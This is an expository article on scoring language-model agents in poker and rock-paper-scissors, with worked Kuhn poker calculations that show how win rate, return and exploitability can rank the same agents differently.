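# Evaluating language-model agents in imperfect-information games: why win rate, long-term return and exploitability can disagree

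## Poker as a test, and the three numbers used to score it

In a game of imperfect information, players have to act without seeing everything that matters to the outcome. Poker is an example because each player holds cards that the opponent cannot see, whereas in chess both players see the whole board. Researchers have tested game-playing programs on poker for decades, and in the last few years they have begun to test language models on it too. A language model set up as an agent reads a text description of the game and answers with an action.

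Researchers commonly use three numbers to score such an agent. Win rate is how often it wins, return is how much money it wins on average, and exploitability is how much an opponent who knew exactly how it plays could win from it. A different agent can come first on each measure.

### One hand

Most of the evidence comes from heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, where "heads-up" means two players and "no-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, includes a complete hand between OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model starts with 200 chips. Before the deal, GPT-5 mini has to put in 1 chip, the small blind, and Sonnet has to put in 2, the big blind. Without these forced bets, a player could keep folding without losing chips until they were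 dealt a great hand.

Each player then gets two private cards. GPT-5 mini has a pair of tens, and Sonnet has the queen and four of clubs. GPT-5 mini raises to 6 chips and Sonnet calls, matching the bet, so the pot is 12. Three shared cards (the flop) are dealt face up: a queen, a seven and a six. Sonnet's pair of queens is now ahead, though neither player can see the other's cards. Sonnet checks (bets nothing), GPT-5 mini bets 4, and Sonnet calls, which brings the pot to 20. The fourth shared card (the turn) is an ace, and both players check. The fifth (the river) is a four, which gives Sonnet a second pair, and Sonnet bets 10.

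GPT-5 mini can fold and lose the 10 chips it has already put in, or it can put in 10 more to compare hands. The pot stands at 30, so a call makes money if it wins more than one time in four. Sonnet would surely bet a queen here, but it might also bet a nine and an eight that missed a straight. GPT-5 mini cannot tell which hand Sonnet has. It calls, both players show their cards (the showdown), and Sonnet collects 40 chips, for a profit of 20 chips, or 10 big blinds.

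The player with the small blind acts first before the flop and last in every later round. Acting last is worth money because the opponent's action has already revealed some information about their cards, so players swap seats after every hand.

### Strategies, and why they have to be random

A strategy gives a probability for each legal action in every situation that the player can distinguish. When Sonnet bets the river, GPT-5 mini is in the same situation whether Sonnet holds the queen or the missed straight, so its strategy must use the same probabilities against both. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, puts the number of such situations at about $6 \times 10^{161}$ for the no-limit version of hold'em played in the old annual computer competitions. Nobody can write out a language model's strategy in full, and it exists only as the answers the model would give if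 asked.

Chess always has an optimal strategy that involves no chance. Schmid uses rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails under imperfect information. A player who chooses predictably loses every round to an opponent who knows the choice, while a player who picks each option at random a third of the time loses nothing on average.

Kuhn poker shows the same thing with bets, and it is small enough to work out by hand. The deck has three cards: jack, queen and king. Each player puts in one chip (the ante) and gets one card, and the third card stays hidden. There is one round of betting, with a single bet of one chip, so a hand can go only five ways:

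| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Check | | Higher card wins 1 chip |
| Check | Bet | Fold | Second player wins 1 |
| Check | Bet | Call | Higher card wins 2 |
| Bet | Fold | | First player wins 1 |
| Bet | Call | | Higher card wins 2 |

Each player can face only six situations (three cards, two betting situations each), so six probabilities make up a complete strategy for one seat.

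If the first player checks, the second player should clearly bet a king. A jack can never win a showdown, so betting it is a bluff. If the second player never bluffs, a first player holding the queen can fold to every bet, and the king earns nothing extra. If the second player always bluffs, the first player can profit by calling every bet with the queen. Calling risks 1 chip to win 3, so it breaks even when one bet in four is a bluff. A first player with the queen is equally likely to face a jack or a king, so the second player reaches that balance by betting every king and one jack in three. GPT-5 mini faced the same odds on the river, where it had to risk 10 chips to win 30.

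### Win rate and return

Let $x_k$ be the chips an agent wins in hand $k$ (negative if it loses), $N$ the number of hands and $B$ the size of the big blind. Then

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{number of hands with } x_k>0}{N},\qquad \text{return}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{x_k}{B}.$$

Win rate is the percentage of hands won, and return is measured in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). An agent that folds its big blind ten times and then wins one hand like Sonnet's has a return of zero and a win rate of 9%.

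A win can also mean winning a whole match. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to Game Arena, reduces each poker episode to a win, a draw or a loss and converts these results into Elo ratings, the scale familiar from chess. So an episode won by one chip counts as much as one won by a thousand.

Academic papers often give return in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/hand. One bb/100 is a hundredth of a big blind per hand, or 10 mbb/hand. For example, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that their program GTO Wizard AI beat an older poker program, Slumbot, by 19.4 bb/100. Li, Wang and Huang (2026) give the same result in *PokerSkill* as 194 mbb/hand. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) uses big blinds per hand, so a return of 1 in that paper equals 100 bb/100. For comparison, strong professionals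 win around 5 bb/100, according to Provost and colleagues.

Poker writers usually call return "win rate". Provost and colleagues, for example, rank models by "luck-adjusted win rate (bb/100)". In a single figure, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the phrase both for the percentage of matches each model won against each opponent and for return in bb/100. GPT-5.2's win rate is therefore both 57% to 76%, depending on the opponent, and 46.6 bb/100. Here, "win rate" always means the share of hands or matches won, and "return" means the money.

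### Best response and exploitability

Both of those numbers depend on who the opponent was. Exploitability does not, because it assumes the worst possible opponent.

The best response to a strategy is whichever strategy earns the most against it. An opponent playing the best response knows every probability in the agent's strategy but still cannot see its cards. Because the agent's strategy is held fixed, finding the best response is a one-player problem. The calculation uses the agent's strategy to work out how likely each of its possible hands is at every point, then selects the most profitable action at each decision, working backwards from the end of the game. Schmid shows that a best response never needs to randomise. A best response to one strategy can be terrible against others. Always choosing paper is the best response to a player who always chooses rock, but it loses every round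 to one who always chooses scissors.

Exploitability is what a best response earns per hand when the players alternate seats:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\pi_2)+\max_{\sigma_2}u_2(\pi_1,\sigma_2)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the agent's strategies in the first and second seats, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the opponent's, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the average winnings of the player in each seat. The formula averages over both seats because they are not equal. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average even if both sides play perfectly.

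*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly different formula, which averages each player's gain from switching to a best response. In a zero-sum game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses, the extra terms cancel and the result is the same. Some papers don't divide by two, which doubles the number. Schmid calls this version NashConv, its usual name. Units also vary. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) gives exploitability as a fraction of the pot.

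Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 per round. Against an opponent who picks at random, the same player breaks even on average, so the weakness would stay hidden however many rounds they played. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* gives a similar reason for measuring exploitability, which is that an agent can do well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their particular flaws while being highly exploitable itself.

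Exploitability measures only a player's worst case. Schmid points out that a strong chess player who loses to one very clever line has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns. Exact calculation is feasible for Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc poker, as *AlphaExploitem* (2026) notes, but *Approximate exploitability* (2020) calls it intractable in large games. For hold'em, researchers therefore have to estimate exploitability by searching for a strong opponent.

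### Equilibrium play and CFR

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing their own. In two-player zero-sum games, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average to anybody, so the exploitability is zero. Poker players call this "GTO", for game-theory optimal. An equilibrium strategy is not guaranteed to win, however. The random rock-paper-scissors player breaks even against someone who always plays rock, when always playing paper would win every round. The guarantee against losing on average also does not hold with three or more players. There may then be several equilibria with different payoffs, and players who each follow a different one can all end up badly off.

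The standard way to calculate equilibrium play in poker is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. A program plays against itself over many rounds. For every action in every situation, it keeps a running total of "regret", which is how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy did, weighted by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to allow that situation. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals for folding, calling and raising are −3, 6 and 2, it calls three-quarters of the time and raises the rest. The strategy in any single round may be bad, but the average over all rounds approaches equilibrium, and the upper bound on its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. In 2015 researchers used a faster variant, CFR+, to essentially solve heads-up limit hold'em, in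 which bet sizes are fixed. No-limit hold'em is far too big to solve this way, so the strongest programs only approximate equilibrium play.

### Connecting a language model to the game

A language model needs software to connect it to the poker game. The software turns the state of the hand into text, sends that text to the model, and reads an action from the reply. The details differ between benchmarks and affect the score.

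Provost and colleagues give the model its cards, the shared cards, the betting so far, a list of legal actions and the allowed range for a raise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give the model a hand history in the format of a popular poker site, and the model must work out which actions are legal. If it chooses an illegal action, it gets one more try. After a second illegal action, the software checks on the model's behalf, or folds if the model faces a bet. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, the software checks or calls if it cannot find an action in the reply or the reply is too long.

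The choice of default can matter a lot. In tests by Provost and colleagues, a dummy player that always checked or called lost 241 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, while one that folded whenever it could lost only 65 bb/100. Defaults can also be common. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, the software failed to extract an action from one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 125 times and succeeded 107 times, so more than half of the actions played for that model were defaults.

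Software can help too. Li and colleagues add a program that selects relevant advice written by human experts, narrows the model's options and checks that its final action is legal. With this program, Claude Opus 4.6's losses to GTO Wizard AI fell from 204 to 80 mbb/hand, a result that measures the model and the program together.

The benchmarks also differ in whether the model sees earlier hands. Provost and colleagues treat each hand separately, and their prompt describes only the current one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues play in episodes of 100 hands and show the model the full text of all earlier hands in the episode. They also reveal both players' private cards after every hand, including hands that ended in a fold, so that models can learn each other's habits faster. Both benchmarks reset chips to the starting amount after each hand.

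Memory complicates exploitability in particular, because the definition assumes one fixed strategy. A model that has read 90 hands of its opponent's play may act differently than it would on hand 1, even with the same cards and bets. To measure such an agent's exploitability, an evaluator has to either specify what the agent had already seen or treat the whole 100-hand episode as a single, much larger game.

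## What exact calculation shows: three metrics, three winners

Kuhn poker is small enough to work out all three metrics exactly, so luck plays no part in the results. In the example below, three agents face the same opponents, and a different agent comes first on each metric. Much of the disagreement comes from how win rate and return are related.

### From win rate to return

Suppose an agent wins a share $p$ of its hands and loses a share $q$ (split pots make up the rest). Let $\bar W$ be its average win and $\bar L$ its average loss, both in big blinds. Then

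$$\text{return}=100\,(p\,\bar W-q\,\bar L).$$

The agent breaks even when $\bar L/\bar W=p/q$. If it wins 80% of its hands and loses 20%, it breaks even when its average loss is four times its average win. With an average win of 1.5 big blinds, the break-even average loss is 6 big blinds, and at an average loss of 7 the agent loses 20 bb/100. An agent that wins only 30% of its hands and loses the other 70% makes 45 bb/100 if its average win is 5 big blinds and its average loss is 1.5.

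*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes the key to good play as having more chips in the pot, on average, when you win than when you lose. This description fits a player who wins about half the time.

One of the simple programs that Provost and colleagues tested went all-in at every opportunity, with a stack of 200 big blinds. This program usually wins a small pot when the opponent folds, but it risks all 200 big blinds when the opponent calls, and the opponent chooses which hands to call with. The program lost 380.6 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, almost six times as much as the program that always folded.

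### The players

Kuhn poker has no blinds, so returns here are in antes per hand. The pool is half equilibrium players and half tight players, who put in a second chip only when they hold the king. The tight player is the "nit" from the Kuhn opponent pool in *AlphaExploitem*. Players alternate seats.

| Player | First seat | Second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Check everything. If the opponent then bets, call with K, call with Q one time in three, fold J | After a check, bet K, bet J one time in three, check Q. Call bets as in the first seat |
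| Tight | Bet K. Check Q and J, and fold them to a bet | After a check, bet only K. Call only with K |
| Agent 1 | Always bet | Always bet after a check, always call a bet |
| Agent 2 | Bet K and J. Check Q, and fold it to a bet | Always bet after a check. Call only with K |
| Agent 3 | Same as equilibrium | Same as equilibrium |

Kuhn poker has many equilibria, but they differ only in the first player's strategy. That player may bet the jack with any probability $\alpha$ up to 1/3, as long as they bet the king with probability $3\alpha$ and call with the queen with probability $1/3+\alpha$. The equilibrium player here uses $\alpha=0$.

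### Win rate and return, deal by deal

The six possible deals are equally likely. Each deal column below lists the agent's card first and the opponent's second, and each entry is the agent's average result in antes.

| Agent, seat | Opponent | J–Q | J–K | Q–J | Q–K | K–J | K–Q | Average | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, either | Equilibrium | 0 | −2 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +4/3 | −1/9 | 11/18 |
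| 1, either | Tight | +1 | −2 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2, first | Equilibrium | 0 | −2 | +1/3 | −1 | +1 | +4/3 | −1/18 | 5/9 |
| 2, second | Equilibrium | 0 | −2 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +4/3 | −1/9 | 11/18 |
| 2, first | Tight | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1/6 | 2/3 |
| 2, second | Tight | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3, first | Equilibrium | −1 | −1 | +2/3 | −4/3 | +4/3 | +1 | −1/18 | 25/54 |
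| 3, second | Equilibrium | −2/3 | −4/3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +4/3 | +1/18 | 29/54 |
| 3, first | Tight | −1 | −1 | +1 | −4/3 | +1 | +1 | −1/18 | 1/2 |
| 3, second | Tight | −1/3 | −1 | +1 | −4/3 | +1 | +1 | +1/18 | 5/9 |

In the top row, Agent 1 always bets, so the result of each deal depends on how the equilibrium player replies. When Agent 1 has the jack against a queen, it wins 1 ante if the queen folds (two times in three) and loses 2 if the queen calls, which averages to zero. A king always calls, so Agent 1 loses 2 against it with either the jack or the queen. The equilibrium player always folds the jack, so Agent 1 wins 1 against it with either the queen or the king. With the king against a queen, Agent 1 wins 1 two times in three and 2 otherwise, or 4/3 on average. The results of the six deals add up to −2/3, an average of −1/9 ante per hand.

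Agent 1 wins 61% of its hands against the equilibrium player but loses a ninth of an ante per hand. No strategy could win more hands against this pool. Neither opponent ever folds a king, so Agent 1 loses whenever its opponent holds one. It wins all the remaining hands except those in which it holds a jack and the equilibrium player calls with a queen. A designer who rewarded an agent only for winning hands could end up with Agent 1.

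Averaging over seats and opponents gives the pool results. Agent 1's return is half of −1/9, or −1/18. Agent 2 loses 1/12 to the equilibrium player and wins 1/4 from the tight player, which averages to +1/12. Agent 3 breaks even against both.

### Exploitability

The next table shows what a best response earns from each seat against each strategy.

| Fixed strategy | Best response sits first | Best response sits second | Exploitability |
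|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 3 | −1/18 | 1/18 | 0 |
| Tight player | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

An opponent can easily beat Agent 1 by folding the jack, putting in the second chip with the king, and calling with the queen. The opponent loses 1 ante with the jack, breaks even with the queen, and wins 2 antes with the king, for an average gain of 1/3 ante per hand.

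Suppose the best response to Agent 2 sits first. With the king it checks, because Agent 2 will then bet any card, and calls to win 2 antes. With the queen it also checks and calls, winning 2 from a jack and losing 2 to a king. With the jack it bets, winning 1 when Agent 2 folds the queen and losing 2 to the king. Over the six deals, it wins 4 antes with the king, breaks even with the queen and loses 1 with the jack. That totals 3 antes, or half an ante per hand.

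Now suppose the best response acts second. Agent 2 checks only with the queen, and then folds to a bet. With the jack, the best response therefore bets after a check, winning 1 from the queen, and folds to a bet, losing 1 to the king. With the queen, it calls, winning 2 from a jack and losing 2 to a king. With the king, it wins 2 from a jack and 1 from a queen. The total is again 3.

All the results together are:

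| | Win rate | Average win | Average loss | Return | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | **63.9%** | 1.04 | 2.00 | −0.056 | 0.333 |
| Agent 2 | 62.5% | 1.04 | 1.52 | **+0.083** | 0.500 |
| Agent 3 | 51.4% | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0 | **0** |

The average wins are almost identical. Agents 1 and 2 also have similar win rates, but Agent 1 never folds, so it loses 2 antes every time it loses, while Agent 2 often loses only 1.

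Agent 2 earns the most from this pool but is also the most exploitable of the three. This can happen because exploitability doesn't depend on how likely the worst-case opponent is. Davis (2015) criticizes the measure for this and notes extensive evidence that it can correlate poorly with one-on-one results against a variety of opponents.

Agent 2's first place also depends on the pool. If a share $t$ of the opponents is tight, its return is

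$$\frac{t}{4}-\frac{1-t}{12}=\frac{4t-1}{12},$$

so it earns more than Agent 3 only while more than a quarter of the pool is tight. An evaluator who chooses the weights therefore has a say in who wins, a problem that returns when the metrics have to be combined. Agent 1 never earns more than Agent 3, and catches up with it only if every opponent is tight.

### Myopic play is different from aggression

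An agent plays myopically when it picks an action for its immediate payoff even though another action has a higher expected return over the rest of the hand or match. The immediate payoff might be a better chance of winning the current pot or a chip saved by folding.

Agent 1 does this when it bets the queen from the first seat against the equilibrium player. The bet wins the pot half the time and loses half an ante on average. Checking, then folding if the opponent bets, wins only a third of the time but loses less, a third of an ante on average.

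Aggression means betting and raising often, and it can be a good idea. *AlphaExploitem* describes a tight-aggressive style as the standard strong way to play, and a loose-aggressive style, which enters more hands, as profitable but high in variance. When the tight player checks to Agent 2's jack, for example, the tight player must have the queen. Agent 2 is then certain to win 1 ante by betting and lose 1 by checking, so bluffing is its best play.

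Passive play can also be short-sighted. Suppose Agent 2 bets from the first seat and its opponent has the queen. Folding saves a chip now but always loses the ante, while calling breaks even on average because Agent 2 is equally likely to have the jack or the king.

Whether a bluff is myopic also depends on how far ahead one looks, because a bluff that is right for a single hand can be wrong for the match. Agent 2 makes a quarter of an ante per hand from the tight player. If that player notices partway through a match and switches to a best response, Agent 2 loses half an ante per hand from then on. Unless Agent 2 also changes its play, it comes out ahead only if the opponent takes more than two-thirds of the match to switch.

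### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

The tight player breaks even against equilibrium play, yet a best response wins a quarter of an ante per hand against it. This is because it makes only frequency mistakes, meaning it uses actions that equilibrium play also uses, but too often or too rarely. It never bluffs with the jack and never calls with the queen.

Neither habit lowers a player's average return against the equilibrium player. The equilibrium player bluffs just often enough that calling and folding with the queen earn the same on average, and calls just often enough that bluffing and checking with the jack earn the same. Provost and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors, the only mistake a player can make is to choose moves with the wrong frequencies.

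A value mistake loses money even against equilibrium play. Agent 1's entire loss to the equilibrium player comes from betting the queen. An opponent with the jack folds but would have lost anyway, while an opponent with the king always calls and wins a second chip. Betting the queen costs 1/18 of an ante per hand in the first seat and 1/6 in the second, which averages to the 1/9 in the table. Always bluffing with the jack costs nothing against this opponent.

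Agent 1 also calls bets with the jack, which can never win a showdown. But this equilibrium player always checks from the first seat, so Agent 1 never calls a bet with the jack against it. Against an equilibrium player who sometimes bet the king first, calling with the jack would lose 2 antes, while folding would lose only 1. So even a value mistake can stay hidden if the opponent's strategy never leads to the situation where it matters.

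Agent 2's one value mistake is betting the queen from the second seat. Against the tight player this bet gains nothing, because a tight player who has checked to a queen must have the jack and will lose whether or not Agent 2 bets. If Agent 2 checked the queen instead, it would win the same hands, so its win rate would stay at 62.5%. Its return would rise from 0.083 to 0.125, because it would lose 1 ante instead of 2 to the equilibrium player's king. It would then lose to nobody in the pool, but its exploitability would still be 0.417, higher than Agent 1's.

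Benchmarks that use a fixed equilibrium-style opponent, such as the one from Provost and colleagues, measure only value mistakes.

### Why a loss to any opponent is a lower bound

An evaluator can always learn something about exploitability from an ordinary match. Let $\tau$ be any opponent, with strategies $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ in the two seats. A maximum over all strategies is at least as large as the value for one of them, so

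$$\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\pi_2)+\max_{\sigma_2}u_2(\pi_1,\sigma_2)\Big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big[u_1(\tau_1,\pi_2)+u_2(\pi_1,\tau_2)\Big].$$

The left side is the agent's exploitability. The right side is the agent's loss per hand to $\tau$ when they alternate seats. Exploitability is therefore at least as large as the agent's loss to any one opponent or its average loss to a pool of opponents.

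The inequality applies to true averages, so over a short match a lucky opponent can win more than the agent's exploitability. It also applies only while the agent's strategy stays fixed.

The bound can be very loose. Agent 1's true exploitability is 0.333 and Agent 2's is 0.500. Their within-pool exploitabilities, the most that any opponent in this pool takes from each, are only 0.111 and 0.083. The within-pool figures therefore reverse the order and make Agent 2 look safer.

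Johanson and colleagues found a much bigger gap in heads-up limit hold'em. One of their test programs, A60, lost 93 mbb/hand to a near-equilibrium program. When they built a counter-strategy specifically for A60, it won 2,170 mbb/hand. (They give results in thousandths of a small bet, which in limit hold'em is the same size as the big blind.)

### Exploiting an opponent without becoming too exploitable

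Agent 2 is a best response to the tight player. It earns a quarter of an ante, the most any strategy could earn against that player, but it is twice as exploitable as the tight player. Best responses are often exploitable. Johanson and colleagues built counter-strategies to seven poker programs and played each one against all seven and a near-equilibrium program. The counter-strategy to a program called A80 won 1,048 mbb/hand from it, but lost an average of 148 mbb/hand across all eight opponents. A60 was extremely exploitable, but every counter-strategy designed for a different program lost to it.

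Their remedy was the restricted Nash response, which uses a model of the opponent to build a modified version of the game. At the start of each hand, a hidden biased coin flip determines whether the opponent must follow the model, which happens with probability $p$, or can play freely. The solution is an equilibrium strategy when $p$ is 0 and a best response to the model when $p$ is 1.

In between, a restricted Nash response with exploitability $\varepsilon$ earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy with exploitability of $\varepsilon$ or less. When the opponent is free, it holds the restricted Nash response to $\varepsilon$ below the value of the game, which is the average result under equilibrium play. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ does at least that well against the free opponent. If that strategy also earned more against the model,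 it would do better overall in the modified game. This is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already a best response to the opponent in that game.

In Kuhn poker, when the tight player is the model and $p$ is anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3, the solution is to play like Agent 3, except that the second seat bluffs with every jack instead of one in three. This strategy earns 1/9 of an ante per hand from the tight player and has an exploitability of 1/9.

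A simpler agent would switch at random between Agents 2 and 3. To earn the same 1/9 from the tight player, it would have to play as Agent 2 in four hands out of nine, and its exploitability would be 2/9. Bluffing more from the second seat is the way to exploit the tight player that adds the least exploitability for a given gain. The random mixture also includes Agent 2's other habits, which add more.

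In hold'em, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ so that exploitability was close to 100 mbb/hand. The restricted response to A80 won 293 mbb/hand from A80, far less than the full counter-strategy's 1,048, but it averaged 46 across the eight opponents. The near-equilibrium program won only 41 from A80 and averaged 56. The restricted responses to A60, S1399, S1239 and PsOpti6 averaged more than the near-equilibrium program, by up to 22 mbb/hand. The limit of 100 comes from a simplified version of hold'em that groups similar hands, so true exploitability in the full game may differ.

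In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) found a similar pattern in Leduc poker. Against one opponent, a restricted response with $p=0.5$ got 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. The trade-off varied a lot between opponents, so they built an agent that adjusts $p$ during play. It begins with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions. Once the counts clearly depart from equilibrium frequencies, it computes a restricted response and that response's exploitability, and plays the response only if its exploitability is within a set limit.

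The agent's average loss therefore cannot exceed the budget against any opponent, apart from a small numerical error in the reference value. A mistaken model of the opponent can only reduce the agent's gains. With the same model and the same $p$, a random mixture of equilibrium play and a best response had an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's agent. Their check requires an exact best-response calculation, so it works only in games small enough for that calculation.

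Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set a stricter standard by requiring their agent to average at least the value of the game over the whole match, whatever the opponent does. They had previously conjectured that an agent that exploits its opponents could not do this, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

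Their solution is to risk only what the opponent has already given away. An opponent gives a "gift" by playing a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy. In one version, the agent keeps a running total of these gifts and plays an equilibrium strategy until the total covers the exploitability of a best response to its model of the opponent. It then plays that best response. The agent calculates the size of each gift by assuming that the opponent plays as well as possible apart from the observed action.

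Suppose such an agent acts first against Agent 1, checks, and sees Agent 1 bet a queen. That bet is a gift that adds 1/6 of an ante to the total. Playing a best response to Agent 1 from the first seat could lose at most 1/9 of an ante more than equilibrium play, so this one gift covers the risk of playing the best response for one hand.

The tight player never gives a gift, because its strategy is a best response to every equilibrium in Kuhn poker. Only value mistakes count as gifts, and the tight player makes only frequency mistakes. A perfectly safe agent can therefore never deviate from equilibrium against it, and an agent that wants to earn anything extra has to accept some risk.

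The original method also needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of whatever strategy the agent starts with. The agent can then exploit opponents and still guarantee a result no worse than that worst case, though the guarantee is weak if the starting strategy is poor.

The same trade-off appears with language models. Li (2026), in *CEO-Poker*, combined language models with a calculator for the chance of winning a showdown and a controller that shifts between equilibrium-style and exploitative play. The system did not beat Slumbot, but a version of it won substantially more money than Slumbot did from clearly flawed opponents. Testing it only against Slumbot would have missed this advantage.

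### Three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who doesn't play a best response to an equilibrium strategy does worse, and the equilibrium player gains whatever the opponent loses. In a three-player game, the third player can gain it instead.

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 chip to each of the others. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, and each then averages zero. But if two players always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 chip per round. This can happen without the other two planning it together.

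An opponent can also hurt another player without reducing its own return. In a known family of equilibria for three-player Kuhn poker, the second player can shift money between the other two by changing its own strategy, while its average loss stays at 1/48 of an ante per hand.

Schmid notes that equilibrium strategies are also harder to compute beyond two players. Jeary and Turrini point out that it is still an open question which strategy should count as optimal even in very small zero-sum games with more than two players.

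"Exploitability" can then refer to several different quantities:

- **Loss to a coalition.** All the other players work together against the agent, as if they were a single opponent. This is a true worst case, but it may be far too pessimistic for a game where players don't cooperate. In the heads-or-tails game, the random player can lose 1 chip per round in this way, and a player who always chooses heads can lose 2.
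- **Gain against copies.** The agent plays in every seat but one, and a best response takes the last seat. In the heads-or-tails game the best response gains nothing against copies of either player, so both score zero.
- **Gain from one change.** Each player's strategy stays fixed except for one, who switches to a best response. This shows how far a whole table is from equilibrium, so the result depends on everyone's strategy and cannot be credited to a single agent.

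Jeary and Turrini suggest using the worst-case payoff of the agent's own starting strategy as the baseline in multiplayer games too. An evaluator could then measure how far the agent's worst-case payoff falls below that baseline when the agent tries to exploit the other players.

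## Experiments with populations of known bots

The Kuhn pool in the previous section contained two kinds of opponent, but researchers also test agents against larger pools of simple programs, or bots, whose code anyone can read. These bots need very little computing power, and in very small games an evaluator can calculate exactly how much each one could lose.

### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

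In 1999 and 2000, the computer scientist Darse Billings ran two competitions for programs that play rock-paper-scissors 1,000 times in a row. Over that many throws, a program can look for patterns in its opponent's moves while trying not to show any itself. Billings barred the random player, which was sure to finish in the middle of the rankings because it cannot exploit weaker programs (Billings, 1999, *RoShamBo Programming Competition*).

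Billings planned to score the entries in two ways. In a round robin, the size of each win counted, which favoured programs that took the most from weak opponents. In an elimination format, the lowest finishers dropped out until only strong programs remained, and the aim was to beat every remaining opponent, even narrowly. A later public contest ranks programs only by the share of matches they win. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the top entries win 80% to 90% of their matches, while a random player wins about half and ranks near the middle.

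*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 bots from these competitions as a benchmark. Some are trivial, such as Rockbot, which always plays rock, and Copybot, which plays whatever beats the opponent's last move. Iocainebot predicts the opponent's next move in several ways and works out responses to each prediction, including what to play if the opponent has anticipated the obvious response. It then uses whichever response would have worked best so far. Greenberg extends Iocainebot with more predictors.

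Let $G(\pi,b)$ be the average number of throws that agent $\pi$ wins against bot $b$ in an episode of 1,000 throws, minus the number it loses. For the pool $P$ of 43 bots,

$$\text{return}(\pi)=\frac{1}{43}\sum_{b\in P}G(\pi,b),\qquad \text{within-pool exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{b\in P}\big[-G(\pi,b)\big],$$

$$\text{combined score}(\pi)=\text{return}(\pi)-\text{within-pool exploitability}(\pi).$$

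Return is therefore measured in throws per episode, with a maximum of 1,000. The table shows some of the bots and two players from outside the pool. The ranks in brackets are the places those two would take if they joined the 43 bots.

| Player | Return | Rank by return | Within-pool exploitability | Combined score | Rank by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 1 | 3.6 | 284.5 | 1 |
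| Iocainebot | 255.0 | 2 | 5.0 | 250.0 | 2 |
| Phasenbott | 232.2 | 3 | 111.7 | 120.5 | 7 |
| Halbot | 212.4 | 4 | 176.2 | 36.2 | 15 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201.0 | (6) | 45.8 | 155.2 | (4) |
| Biopic | 196.4 | 6 | 36.7 | 159.7 | 3 |
| Russrocker4 | 172.3 | 8 | 529.8 | −357.4 | 29 |
| Shofar | 152.0 | 11 | 16.9 | 135.1 | 5 |
| Uniform random | 0.0 | (28) | 9.3 | −9.3 | (18) |

Greenberg and Iocainebot lead on both return and combined score, but the order of the other bots differs a lot between the two measures. Russrocker4 is eighth by return but 29th by combined score, because one bot beats it by 530 throws. It came fourth in the first competition, and Phasenbott came second, according to the International Computer Games Association's *Roshambo* page. A heavy loss to one opponent has little effect on a program's place when that place depends on its total over the whole field.

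The combined score treats the same loss very differently. An agent's worst opponent counts once in the average, like every other bot, and then again in full, so it has 44 times the weight of any other bot. Lanctot and colleagues subtract one metric from the other because both use the same unit, and they note that an evaluator could choose other weights. (A later section compares other ways of combining the metrics.)

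The uniform random player's true exploitability is zero. The estimate of 9.3 comes mostly from taking the highest of 43 noisy results, a bias explained in the section on searching for strong opponents.

### A language model against the same bots

Chinchilla is a family of language models that DeepMind introduced in 2022, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Lanctot and colleagues used it to predict an opponent's moves in repeated rock-paper-scissors, without training it on the game. In the prompt, they told it that a repeated game was in progress, listed all the throws so far, and asked it to guess the next move. The software took whichever of R, P and S the model gave the highest probability as the opponent's next move, and played the move that beats it. It then added the real throws to the prompt and repeated the process.

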